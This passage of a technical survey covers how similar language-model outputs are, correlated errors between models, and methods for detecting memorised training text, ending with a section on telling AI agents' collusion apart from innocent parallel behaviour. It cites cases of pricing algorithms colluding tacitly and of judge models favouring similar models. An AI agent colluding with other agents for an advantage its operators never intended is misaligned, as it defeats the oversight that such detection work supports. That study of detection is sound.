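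Qiu and colleagues conclude that models "say similar things in different words". Embeddings give the highest N of all 25 measures, while stock openings vary almost as much between different models as between random pairs. Shared wording between agents on different models is therefore stronger evidence of collusion than shared meaning. Shared wording is weaker evidence when the agents run on the same model, because a model tends to reuse its own phrases.

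N has the same weakness as the original Hivemind baseline because most of its random pairs are responses to different prompts. The embedding distance between models is 74% greater than the distance within a model, but this hardly affects N because random pairs are much further apart. Schaeffer and colleagues found a distance of about 0.3 between different ideas on the same prompt. If the baseline were 0.3 instead of 0.895, N would fall from 0.905 to 0.62. The two studies used different embedding models, so this only illustrates how much the baseline matters. Qiu and colleagues recommend using N to rank measures and reading the distances alongside it.

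Qiu and colleagues also compared releases from 2024 to 2026 in five model families. Responses from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while responses from different models became less alike on 14 of 21. But the embedding distance between models fell by 10%, even though the sentence-matching distance rose by 9.6%. The models varied in size and design from year to year, and large commercial models were too expensive to include, so the trend may not hold for the strongest systems.

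### When two models make the same mistake

On tasks with a right answer, two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are right. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore looked only at questions both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two models chose the same wrong answer. Their data came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests.

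| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The random baseline is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options, while those on Helm have four. Every pair of models on Hugging Face agreed more often than the baseline, as did 97.5% of pairs on Helm. Agreement was higher when both models were accurate, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for whether the models shared a developer.

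As with the Hivemind, the baseline is too easy to beat. Test writers choose plausible wrong options, and one is often more tempting than the others. Suppose that on every question one of three wrong options attracts 75% of the wrong answers and the other two attract 12.5% each. Two models that err independently would then choose the same wrong answer 59% of the time, which is almost exactly the Helm average. Errors in the answer key would also raise agreement, because two models that both give the true answer would count as making the same mistake. Such errors might also explain part of the rise in agreement with accuracy, since they make up a larger share of a better model's supposed mistakes.

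Agreement on wrong answers also leaves out how often two models fail on the same questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure that covers both. They call it CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, and it has the same form as the adjusted Rand index:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

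The observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over the questions. If a model gives probabilities for its options, CAPA uses those instead of only the top choice. The chance agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach. For accuracies a₁ and a₂ and questions with k options, it is

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1).

The first term is the chance that both models are right. The second is the chance that both pick the same wrong option, if all wrong options are equally likely. Two models with 90% accuracy on four-option questions should agree 81.3% of the time by chance. If they agree on 86%, κ is 0.25, which means their excess over chance is a quarter of the largest excess possible. Two models with 50% accuracy should agree 33.3% of the time by chance, so κ is also 0.25 if they agree on 50%.

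Goel and colleagues applied this to 130 models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models, the higher κ was.

Two models can have a positive κ without any connection between them. Suppose both models always get the easy half of a test right, and each independently gets half of the remaining questions right. With four options, they agree on 66.7% of all questions. Their overall accuracy is 75%, which gives a chance agreement of 58.3% and a κ of 0.2. The agreement above chance arises only because some questions are harder than others. Goel and colleagues checked whether difficulty could explain the rise in similarity with accuracy that they found. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, which makes that explanation less likely. A single κ still needs to be compared with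 the values for other models on the same test.

Shared mistakes matter most when one model checks another. A judge model that makes the same error as the model it is grading will mark the wrong answer as correct. In one example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model's answers correct 71% of the time and a large Llama model's 67% of the time, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%. Judges still gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Unusually high agreement on wrong answers can also suggest that one model derives from another, or that one agent copied from another.

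### Why independent answers are alike

Sharing a prompt has the largest measured effect on similarity, raising the median cosine to at least 0.70 even when the ideas differ. A model's general style adds almost nothing when the responses have no common subject. Schaeffer and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.111 between one model's responses to different prompts, and 0.109 when the responses came from different models. The wording of the prompt often matters little. *Artificial Hivemind* tested 42 models on four paraphrases of each of 30 prompts, and found an average similarity of 0.821 between responses to the same wording and 0.781 between responses to different wordings.

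Stronger changes to the prompt do have an effect. Schaeffer and colleagues told models in one version to write as a poet known for startling imagery. In another, they told models to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. Across twelve topics, the most common idea fell from 48% of the responses they could classify to about 35%. The share they could not classify also rose, so the true effect is uncertain.

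Outputs can be similar because a prompt has few good answers. Anyone who completes "as busy as a …" will probably write "bee", and correct responses to a factual question will agree. This seems to matter less among open-ended prompts. *Artificial Hivemind* had three people estimate how many reasonable answers each prompt allowed. The average similarity was 0.800 for prompts where at least one person estimated more than 20, and 0.837 for the rest. This division is crude because the raters often disagreed widely about the same prompt, but models evidently repeat themselves even when many other answers are available.

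Overlapping training data is a likely cause, but the evidence is indirect. Kim and colleagues found that two models on Hugging Face agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often if they shared a developer, and about 8 points more often if they shared a base architecture. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2 points. Two related Llama models, one of which Meta had extended to handle images, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. However, models from one developer share much more than data, and models from different developers also produce similar outputs. *Artificial Hivemind* suggests that developers may use similar data sources or train on text from one another's models, but does not establish the cause. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models on separate data and compare their answers.

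The evidence on preference training is somewhat more direct. This stage trains a model towards responses that people or other models prefer, which could push different models towards the same popular style. Schaeffer and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on human feedback produced less varied outputs than models trained on example answers alone. Qiu and colleagues followed two models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, through successive stages. After training on example answers, the embedding distance between them was 0.252. Preference training reduced it to 0.172, and a final stage that rewards answers a program can check reduced it to 0.164.

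That is a fall of about a third with preference training, but in only two models. Both come from the Allen Institute for AI, which may have used some of the same preference data for each, so the shared data rather than the method might have made them converge. However, the models grew further apart in their use of headings and stock openings. Qiu and colleagues cite another study in which variety fell at different stages, depending on the training data and process.

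### A null distribution for one million responses

A similarity threshold of 0.8 would be useless for finding contact among 1,000 agents that all answered the same 1,000 prompts, because too many pairs of independent answers would exceed it. The agents would produce 499.5 million pairs of answers to the same prompt. If each pair expressed different ideas and scored like the pairs that Schaeffer and colleagues examined, between 100 million and 160 million would exceed 0.8. Pairs of answers to different prompts would add about 250 million more, because they are far more numerous, even though only 0.05% of them exceed the threshold.

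The most reliable way to get a null distribution is to run new copies of the same model in isolation, with the same prompt, instructions, files and sampling settings. If the suspected agents run on different models, the null distribution should come from pairs of those models. It should also include pairs that express the same idea. Schaeffer and colleagues excluded such pairs because they wanted to know what a high cosine indicates about ideas. But agents often have the same idea without any contact, so excluding those pairs here would make ordinary agreement look suspicious.

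Each prompt needs its own distribution of similarity scores. In the comparison of embedding groups, the median similarity between groups was above 0.7 for 30 of the 50 prompts and below it for the rest, so a score that is normal for one prompt may be rare for another. Suppose the investigator collects 200 isolated answers to one prompt, which make 19,900 pairs, and 1% of the pairs score above 0.95. Two agents that score 0.95 are unremarkable, because about 5,000 of the 499,500 pairs of agents should score above that without contact. The 19,900 pairs provide less information than the same number of independent pairs would, because each answer appears in 199 of them, and one unusual answer can change the top of the distribution.

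### What duplicates do to an evaluation

Similar responses cause the same problem in measuring a model's performance. Suppose an evaluator grades 1,000 responses as right or wrong, and the responses form 100 groups of ten near-duplicates. If one response in a group is wrong, the others probably are too, so the 1,000 grades contain much less information than 1,000 independent grades would.

The correlation between grades within a group, ρ, determines how much less. If each grade has variance σ² and each group has m members, then each response is correlated with m − 1 others. The variance of the average over n responses is

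σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]/n.

For independent responses it would be σ²/n. The effective sample size, which is the number of independent responses that would give the same precision, is therefore

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

For 1,000 responses in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.8, this gives 1,000/8.2, or about 122. The table shows the 95% margin of error for a model that is right half the time.

| Correlation within groups | Effective sample size | Margin of error |
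|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | ±3.1 points |
| 0.2 | 357 | ±5.2 points |
| 0.5 | 182 | ±7.3 points |
| 0.8 | 122 | ±8.9 points |
| 1 | 100 | ±9.8 points |

An evaluator who ignored the groups would report a margin of 3.1 points instead of the true 8.9, and might wrongly conclude that a five-point difference between two models was real. Collecting more responses per group hardly helps. Grading 10,000 responses in 100 groups of 100 would give an effective sample of only 125, while grading the same number in 1,000 groups of ten would give 1,220.

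Large groups of correlated responses reduce the effective sample size the most, because the number of correlated pairs grows with the square of the group's size. If one agent wrote 1,000 of the pool's one million responses (0.1%) as variations of a single answer, with a correlation of 0.8 between their grades, and all other responses were independent, the effective sample size would fall to about 556,000. Keeping only one of the variations would raise it to about 999,000.

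But deleting duplicates changes what the average measures. If users receive the same wrong answer 1,000 times, an estimate of how often they receive wrong answers should count all 1,000. The evaluator can instead keep the duplicates and correct the margin of error, for example by resampling whole groups of responses rather than single responses, as Qiu and colleagues do when they resample their prompts.

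The formula uses the correlation between grades, so a cosine of 0.8 can't take its place. Two answers can have a high cosine even though one is right and the other wrong, and two differently worded answers can contain the same mistake. Removing near-duplicate text therefore doesn't make the remaining grades independent. If all 1,000 agents answer the same 1,000 prompts and their grades on each prompt have a correlation of only 0.1, the million responses are equivalent to about 9,900 independent ones, even if no two of them share a sentence.

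## Detecting memorised text in model outputs

If a response shares 200 consecutive words with a novel, the match is almost certainly not a coincidence. The model may still not have memorised the words, because they could have come from the prompt or from a web page that a search tool returned. An investigator has to find the match, which can mean searching trillions of tokens of training data, and then rule out the other explanations.

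### Verbatim, near-verbatim and extractable text

A model has memorised a passage when its weights, the numbers adjusted in training, hold enough information to reproduce it. The passage is extractable if some prompt makes the model reproduce it. In the usual test, the model has to continue a training passage for 50 tokens. Extraction is verbatim if all 50 match the original, and near-verbatim if the output is within a stated distance of it, such as five inserted, deleted or replaced tokens.

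Most models choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce the passage on one attempt and something else on the next. For that reason *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* works with probabilities. If the model gives the 50 target tokens the probabilities p₁ to p₅₀, each computed after the correct tokens before it, the probability of an exact copy is

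p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀.

The paper counts a passage as extractable if the model would produce it in at least one attempt in 1,000 (p ≥ 0.001). Even this low threshold requires a geometric mean probability of 0.87 per token, which a model rarely reaches on prose it has not memorised.

In one example, Meta's Llama 1 13B received the first half of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. Taking the most likely token at every step produced a slightly altered version, so a test of that output alone would have found no verbatim extraction. Yet the model had a 14% chance of writing the exact passage. A failed extraction is therefore weak evidence that a model has not memorised a passage, especially if the researchers tried only one prompt, once.

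### From a match to memorisation

The inference from "this output matches a training document" to "the model memorised it" has three premises:

1. The text was in the training data.
2. It is too long or unusual for the model to have produced it by chance.
3. It came from neither the prompt nor a search tool.

| Matched text | In the training data? | Too long or unusual for chance? | From neither the prompt nor a search tool? |
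|---|---|---|---|
| A proverb of six words | almost certainly, many times | too short to tell from length alone | usually |
| A licence notice of 100 words in a program | almost certainly, many times | yes | doubtful if the agent was editing files that contain the notice |
| 80 words quoted from a news article | only if the article predates the end of data collection and the developer collected a copy | yes | doubtful if the agent could search the web |
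| A 300-word page of a novel | likely for a well-known book | yes | yes, if the prompt gave only the title and the agent had no search tool |

The model presumably learned the proverb in training, but so many documents contain it that we can infer almost nothing about any one of them from a match.

Even a long match with the training data may not show which document a model learned the text from. Peng and colleagues found a licence notice in text that GPT-Neo, an open model from 2021, wrote without any prompt. It matched a notice in the training data almost word for word, apart from the copyright holder's name and a few gaps. The model had memorised the notice, but a great many programs carry the same one, so nobody can tell which copies it learned from. Another output matched the heading of a United States appeals court decision, except that it named Thomas Johnson and case 09-4269, while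 the training document named John Mowad Johnson and case 11-4269. This is good evidence that the model memorised the template, but not that it memorised that particular case.

If a news article was published after the developer stopped collecting training data, it was not in that data, and the matching words probably came from the prompt or a search. If it was published earlier, the investigator needs the agent's logs to check for those sources. Even then, the article may quote a speech that dozens of other sites also printed.

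Only the page from the novel satisfies all three premises without much further work. It still doesn't show that the model memorised the rest of the book, or that the developer trained on the book itself rather than on a website that reproduced the page.

The third premise requires the least computation to check, so it makes sense to check it first. The program compares each response with its own prompt and tool results, which takes one comparison per response, or a million for the pool. It can then set aside any text copied from those sources before searching the training data.

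The more text a program searches, the longer a match must be to distinguish memorisation from coincidence. Comparing a million 500-token responses with a trillion-token corpus involves 5 × 10²⁰ pairs of starting points. If each successive token agrees with probability 0.1, about 50 billion runs of ten tokens would match by chance, but practically none of 50. In formulaic text such as court headings, the probability might be 0.5, and about 440,000 runs of 50 tokens would then match by chance, but practically none of 100. These probabilities are illustrative, but they suggest that the customary 50 tokens are enough for ordinary prose and too few for templates. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, count only passages with at least 100 matching words.

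### Exact search with a suffix array

A suffix is the part of a text from some position to its end. A suffix array lists the starting positions of all the suffixes in alphabetical order. The table shows the array for "banana", with # added to mark the end and sorted before every letter. The last column gives the letter just before each suffix. The suffix that starts at the first letter has nothing before it, so its entry is #.

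| Row | Starting position | Suffix | Letter before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | # | a |
| 2 | 6 | a# | n |
| 3 | 4 | ana# | n |
| 4 | 2 | anana# | b |
| 5 | 1 | banana# | # |
| 6 | 5 | na# | a |
| 7 | 3 | nana# | a |

Every occurrence of "ana" begins a suffix, and sorting puts those suffixes next to one another, in rows 3 and 4. The program finds them by checking the middle of the list, discarding the half that can't contain "ana", and repeating this with what is left. Here, "ana" occurs twice, at positions 4 and 2. Each step halves the list, so in a corpus of a trillion tokens, finding the first matching row takes about 40 steps, and finding the last takes about 40 more.

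Sorting the suffixes is the slow part, because two of them may agree for thousands of tokens before they differ. Khan and Pandey (2026) use prefix doubling in *Cascade*, which first sorts and ranks the suffixes by their first letter. To sort by two letters, it pairs each suffix's rank with the rank of the suffix one position later. To sort by four, it pairs the new ranks two positions apart. In "banana", the suffixes "ana#" and "anana#" are tied after two letters but separate in the next round. Each round doubles the number of letters compared, so even a repeated passage of 1,000 tokens takes only about ten rounds.

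Cascade, which runs on a graphics processor, indexed the 238 billion tokens of the Pile, a public training dataset, in 37 minutes. On the corpora that Khan and Pandey tested, it was 3.0 to 8.2 times as fast as the program behind Infini-gram, a widely used search engine for training data. Storage remains a problem, because a trillion tokens take up 2 TB at two bytes per token, and their suffix array takes up another 5 TB at five bytes per suffix.

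### A smaller index

The FM-index, which Ferragina and Manzini introduced in 2000, needs much less space because it keeps the last column of the table and only a sample of the starting positions. The column, read from top to bottom, is "annb#aa", the Burrows–Wheeler transform of the text. The transform tends to put equal letters together, so it compresses well.

A search for "ana" starts from the last letter and works backwards:

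- The suffixes that begin with "a" are in rows 2 to 4.
- The letters before them are n, n and b, so two of the three continue backwards to "na". They are the first and second n in the column, and therefore belong to the first and second suffixes that begin with n, in rows 6 and 7.
- The letters before those rows are both a, the second and third a in the column. They belong to the second and third suffixes that begin with "a", in rows 3 and 4.

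This gives the same two rows as before. The rule works because occurrences of the same letter appear in the same order in the column as they do at the start of the sorted suffixes. The program stores the starting positions of only some rows. To find the position of any other row, it uses the same rule to step backwards through the text until it reaches a row with a stored position, then adds the number of steps to that position.

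In *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) indexed 45.6 TB of text this way, including the Pile and three recent web crawls. Indexing took 50 days on one machine with 128 virtual processors, and the index is 0.44 times the size of the text. They estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl, a public archive of about 1,000 TB of web text, would take 1,200 machine-days.

Saving this space makes searches slower. Counting the occurrences of a string of up to ten bytes takes up to 0.4 seconds, and counting those of a 1,000-byte string takes 8 to 25 seconds, depending on the corpus. If a program looked up a short stretch of text starting at each word of a million 500-word responses, it would make about 500 million queries. Run one after another at 0.4 seconds each, they would take more than six years.

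The program can make fewer queries if only long matches matter. If it cuts the response into blocks of 25 tokens, any run of 49 matching tokens contains at least one complete block. A response of 500 tokens then needs 20 queries instead of nearly 500, and the program can extend the matches it finds in both directions. An investigator with a large pool and enough disk space would still do better with a full suffix array.

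### Near-duplicate search with compact windows

An exact search for 25-token blocks will miss a passage if the model changes one word in every ten. MinHash tolerates such changes, but the copied passage could begin and end anywhere in a training document. A document of n tokens contains n(n + 1)/2 contiguous sequences, so computing a separate signature for each is infeasible.

Peng and colleagues avoid this by grouping sequences that have the same smallest hash value. Adding a token to a sequence usually leaves its smallest value unchanged, so neighbouring sequences tend to share it. In their example, a text has 17 tokens, and only sequences of at least five tokens count. The token at position 1 has a hash value of 30, the one at position 6 has 20, and those at positions 7, 8 and 13 have 33, 40 and 10. The other tokens before position 13 all have values of 50 or more, and the four tokens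 after it have values above 10.

The smallest value, 10, is at position 13, so it is the minimum of every sequence that includes that position. A single record, called a compact window, covers all these sequences. The remaining sequences lie entirely to the left or right of position 13. The right side has only four tokens, which is too short, so the program repeats the procedure on the left side, where the smallest value is 20. It stops when every remaining piece has fewer than five tokens.

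| Smallest value | Its position | Sequences start at | Sequences end at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 1 to 13 | 13 to 17 |
| 20 | 6 | 1 to 6 | 6 to 12 |
| 30 | 1 | 1 | 1 to 5 |
| 33 | 7 | 7 | 7 to 12 |
| 40 | 8 | 8 | 8 to 12 |

Five windows cover all 91 sequences of five or more tokens, and each such sequence belongs to exactly one window.

The expected number of windows has a simple formula. Let S(n) be the expected number for n distinct tokens with minimum length t. The smallest hash value is equally likely to be at any position, and it creates one window and leaves two shorter pieces. For n of at least t, this gives

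S(n) = 1 + (2/n) × [S(0) + S(1) + … + S(n − 1)].

Multiplying by n and subtracting the same equation for n − 1 leaves nS(n) = (n + 1)S(n − 1) + 1, which rearranges to

[S(n) + 1]/(n + 1) = [S(n − 1) + 1]/n.

The ratio is the same for every n from t upwards. A text of exactly t tokens has one window, so the ratio is 2/(t + 1), and

S(n) = 2(n + 1)/(t + 1) − 1.

For n = 17 and t = 5, the expected number of windows is 2 × 18/6 − 1 = 5. The example also has 5 windows, but other hash values could have produced from 3 to 13.

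To search, the program computes the hash values of a passage from the output and collects the windows with the same values. With 32 hash functions and a threshold of 0.8, a training sequence counts as a near-duplicate if at least 26 of its values match the passage's. The index needs a set of windows for each hash function. The Pile has 825 GB of raw text, and one set of its windows took up about 100 GB at a minimum length of 100 tokens. Peng and colleagues use 64 functions for passages of this length, which would need about 6.4 TB.

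The experiments used small models that are now mostly of historical interest. Each model wrote 1,000 texts without a prompt, and the program searched for every 32-token stretch. For a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters, 2.3% of the stretches had a match at a threshold of 1.0, 3.3% at 0.9 and 4.8% at 0.8. A version with 2.7 billion parameters reached 7.2% at 0.8. Larger models usually memorise more, but the GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters had more matches than the one with 345 million.

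Even the 2.3% figure doesn't measure verbatim copying. The method compares sets of single tokens, ignoring their order, and a threshold of 1.0 requires only that all 32 hash values match. Two stretches of text with a true similarity of 0.95 would pass about 19% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues extended the approach to weighted Jaccard similarity, which can count repeated words and give common words less influence. Repetition makes the windows harder to compute because each occurrence of a token gets its own hash value. A passage's smallest value may come from the fourth occurrence of a word, in which case that value applies only to sequences that contain all four occurrences. The number of windows produced by their algorithm, MonoActive, grows in proportion to n + n log f, where f is the number of times the most frequent token occurs. They prove that no method of this type can improve on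 that rate in the worst case. The introduction reports speed-ups over the previous method of up to 26 times for building the index and up to 3 times for searching it. The abstract reports a speed-up of up to 4.7 times but doesn't specify the step.

### How much of a book a model reproduces

Neither index measures how much of a long work appears in an output. Ahmed and colleagues developed a measure for this, near-verbatim recall or nv-recall, and applied it to four commercial models in August and September 2025. The models received a short opening passage from a book and repeated requests to continue. The program then compared everything they wrote with the original:

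1. It finds the longest run of words that the output and the book share, then repeats the search on either side of it. This produces a list of matching blocks in the order of the book.
2. It joins neighbouring blocks if at most two words separate them in each text and the two gaps differ by no more than one word. It discards any block with fewer than 20 matching words.
3. It joins the remaining blocks if at most ten words separate them and the gaps differ by no more than three. It discards any with fewer than 100 matching words.

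If m is the number of matching words in the blocks that remain, and |B| is the number of words in the book, then

nv-recall = m/|B|.

The measure is deliberately strict. If a model reproduces a 150-word passage but changes every tenth word, the program joins the pieces and counts the 135 matching words. If the model replaces 12 consecutive words in the middle, the program counts nothing, although the model copied 138 of the 150 words. The gap is too wide to join, and each 69-word half is too short to count by itself. The program can also miss text copied in the wrong order, and it counts repeated text only once.

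The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and the longest passage from *A Game of Thrones* in a separate run.

| Model | nv-recall, *Harry Potter* | Longest passage, *Harry Potter* | Longest passage, *A Game of Thrones* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 1,091 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | 138 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | 836 words |
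| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | none |

These figures can't be used to rank the models. Each comes from a single run, and the settings differed between models because Ahmed and colleagues chose those that recovered the most text. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% mainly reflects where it stopped. The books were not typical either, since most came from an earlier study's list of books that another model had heavily memorised. Even so, most runs recovered no more than 10% of the book. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered more than 94% of four books, two of them still in copyright in the United States.

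A low percentage can still represent a lot of copying. GPT-4.1's 4.0% is about 3,200 words, and Grok 3's 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, a much longer book, is about 3,700. An output with a high percentage can also differ from the original. Claude's version of *The Great Gatsby* scored 97.5% but included long stretches of the novel more than once.

A model can score zero on a book and still generate text that resembles its content. GPT-4.1's continuation of *A Game of Thrones* had the right characters and a similar scene. Where the novel has "A shadow emerged from the dark of the wood", the model wrote "A shadow emerged from the trees". The two scenes' embeddings would probably be very similar. But the scenes share too few words to show that the model was reproducing the page, and it could have learned the plot from summaries.

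### The probability of a near-verbatim copy

A single output also gives a poor idea of how often a model would leak a passage. A program can compute the probability of an exact copy of a 50-token passage by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Repeating this for every near-verbatim copy is impractical, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion sequences differ from the passage in at most two positions.

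An alternative is to run the prompt many times and count the near-verbatim copies. If the true probability of a copy is 0.01, it takes about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, by the rule of three. If the probability is 0.001, a reliable estimate takes about 100,000 attempts, which produce about 100 copies and give a relative standard error of roughly 10%.

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* gives a useful estimate of how likely a model is to reproduce a passage almost word for word, using about as much computation as 20 attempts at generating it. At each step, its program extends each of the 20 most probable partial continuations with the 40 most likely next tokens, then keeps the 20 most probable of the resulting 800. After the last token, it takes all 800, discards those more than five edits from the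 passage, and adds up the probabilities of the rest.

The total is a lower bound because the program computes the exact probability of each near-verbatim copy it includes, but includes only some of them. The method works well for memorised text because a 50-token continuation with a probability of at least 0.001 can contain at most nine tokens that aren't the model's most likely choice. Each such token has a probability of at most 0.5, so ten of them would bring the total probability below 0.001. In a test on one passage, the bound was 89% of the probability estimated from 10,000 attempts. But a low bound does not show that the risk is low, since the search can discard a near-verbatim continuation early on.

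Llama 1 13B would copy the *Gatsby* passage verbatim 14% of the time, but the probability of a near-verbatim copy is at least 72%. The paper also tested 10,000 Wikipedia passages on OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. The table shows the share of these passages that each test found extractable.

| Test | Exact copies only | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| One output, always taking the most likely token | 0.61% | 1.62% |
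| Probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The usual test (top left) finds less than a quarter of the passages counted in the bottom right. A control with 5,000 passages written after the model's training data ended supports the higher figure. Its rates stayed close to zero, so allowing five edits rarely made an ordinary guess look like a copy.

Small differences in formatting can hide a copy from exact search. For Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 passages became extractable only when the test allowed edits, and 1,289 of them had no chance of appearing exactly under the sampling settings. In one case, the model had at least a 78% chance of producing a version that differed from the original only in the spacing around a dash. Exact search would miss that version unless the program standardised the punctuation first.

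### Copy counts as evidence

Repetition in the training data makes extraction much more likely. Peng and colleagues cite earlier work in which models generated a sequence with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one with a single copy. One might hope to infer from a model's behaviour whether a sentence was in its training data.

Many tests for memorised text use the model's loss on a sentence, which is the average of −ln p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model assigns to each token. A low loss means that the sentence was easy to predict. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, tested this approach on OLMo 2 and Pythia, two model families with public training data, and used Infini-gram to count the exact copies of each sentence in that data. Most of the sentences came from the middle of six classic novels.

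The table shows how well the loss of OLMo 2 1B separated sentences in the training data from sentences with no exact copy there. Most sentences in the second group differed from a real sentence by one word. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen training sentence has a lower loss than a randomly chosen sentence from the second group, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Copies in the training data | AUC |
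|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 0.66 |
| 10 to 99 | 0.59 |
| 100 to 999 | 0.57 |
| Famous lines, median 1,192 | 0.83 |

The test did not work better as the number of copies rose from 1 to 999. It worked much better on the famous lines, but there were only 12 of them, and the 95% interval runs from 0.65 to 0.98.

Nik Khah compared the same 747 sentences in OLMo 2 and Pythia to separate the effect of repetition from how easy each sentence is to predict. If repetition lowers loss, OLMo 2 should have the lower loss on sentences that are more common in its training data than in Pythia's. Within each novel, the rank correlation had the expected sign but was only −0.08 for models of about 7 billion parameters and −0.07 for those of about 13 billion. Differences in copy counts explained less than 1% of the variation in loss, and the correlation for the larger models was not statistically significant.

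The signal becomes strong for sentences with more than about 1,000 copies, but it is also confounded there. These sentences are mostly famous openings and quotations, and they are common in both collections, so the comparison between families no longer works. A low loss could come from exact repetition or from something else that makes a famous sentence easy to predict, such as discussion and imitation of it.

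The choice of control sentences can also make a sentence look memorised when it isn't. Replacing one word with a near-synonym raised the loss in more than 90% of pairs, but the gap was about as large whether the original had one copy or a hundred. The author's own word usually fits better, and the model can predict that without having memorised the sentence. Using newly written modern prose as the controls, instead of altered famous lines, raised the AUC for the same 12 famous lines from 0.83 to 0.94.

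This evidence comes from one preprint on English fiction and fairly small models. In the largest model (13 billion parameters), the gap between original and altered sentences grew with the number of copies once the famous lines were included, so bigger models might show a clearer signal. For now, strong evidence from a loss test that an ordinary sentence was memorised is more likely to reflect the wording or the controls than memorisation.

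Exact counts also understate how often a model has seen a sentence, since a different quotation mark is enough to exclude a copy. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye found in *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) that altered copies contribute to memorisation too. A passage with one exact copy may have hundreds of close variants in the training data, which could partly explain why exact counts predict loss so poorly. A developer can therefore remove every exact duplicate and still train a model that memorises the passage. Searching for near-duplicates doesn't completely solve this, because changing 5% of the words in a long text is enough to put it below a Jaccard threshold of 0.8 with three-word shingles.

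### When the training data are secret

Outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial models, so evidence for the first premise has to come from the output. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the output can provide it, because a model can only memorise text that was in its training data. If memorisation is by far the best explanation of an output, the text must have been there. The argument works for thousands of consecutive words from a novel when the prompt supplied only the opening. It establishes that those words were in the data in some form, but not necessarily that the developer had the whole book. If the output is a near-complete copy of the book, scattered quotations are an implausible source, but the output still doesn't identify which file the text came from.

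Public collections of text can make it more or less plausible that a model was trained on a given passage. Xu and colleagues found that web crawls contained up to 40% of the test entries in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. A developer who used those crawls could easily have trained on the entries, but may have filtered them out.

Failure to extract a text is weak evidence that a model was not trained on it. As a control, Ahmed and colleagues tested a novel published in July 2025, after data collection for all four models had ended. None of the models could continue its opening, as expected for a book that was almost certainly absent from their training data. But none could continue *The Duchess War* either, a 2012 novel that may well have been included because it is in Books3, a collection that developers have used for training.

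Loss tests and decoding-constrained beam search need token probabilities, which commercial services often withhold. An outsider can still run the same prompt many times and count how many outputs copy the memorised text. If 300 independent attempts produce no copies, the chance that the prompt produces one on any given attempt is probably below 1%, although a different prompt might still elicit the text.

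A newspaper could run a similar test on its own archive. With web search turned off, it would give the model the openings of articles published before and after the training data cutoff, then compare the continuations with the originals. Older articles may have more copies online and cover more familiar events, so a slightly higher average similarity for them would prove little. If the model accurately continued one of them for several hundred words, those differences would matter little.

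## What similar outputs can show about collusion

If two agents write out the same memorised passage, the match is no evidence that they were in contact, because each agent's model could have learned the passage in training. Most similar outputs have an innocent explanation of this kind. To show collusion, an investigator with a similarity score also has to show that the agents influenced one another, and did so for an advantage that nobody in charge intended.

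### Parallel behaviour, conformity, coordination and collusion

Parallel behaviour is agreement between models that did not influence each other. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This could happen without any coordination because one wrong option was often more attractive than the others. Parallel errors can still do harm. On the same test, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

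Conformity means moving towards what others have already chosen. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) let agents see one another's choices between two meaningless options, and large groups often became unanimous. *Science Advances* published a version of the study in 2026.

Coordination includes conformity and every other way agents influence one another. Operators often want it. For example, two coding agents coordinate if they agree in a shared file that one will write a program and the other will test it.

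Collusion is coordination for an unintended advantage, and it doesn't require messages. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 paper by Calvano and colleagues in which pricing algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price without exchanging messages. A seller can influence a rival just by reacting to its prices. Similar prices would not reveal the collusion, because competing sellers with the same costs also charge similar prices. Better evidence is that prices are above the competitive level, or that one algorithm responds to a price cut in a way that makes cutting prices unprofitable.

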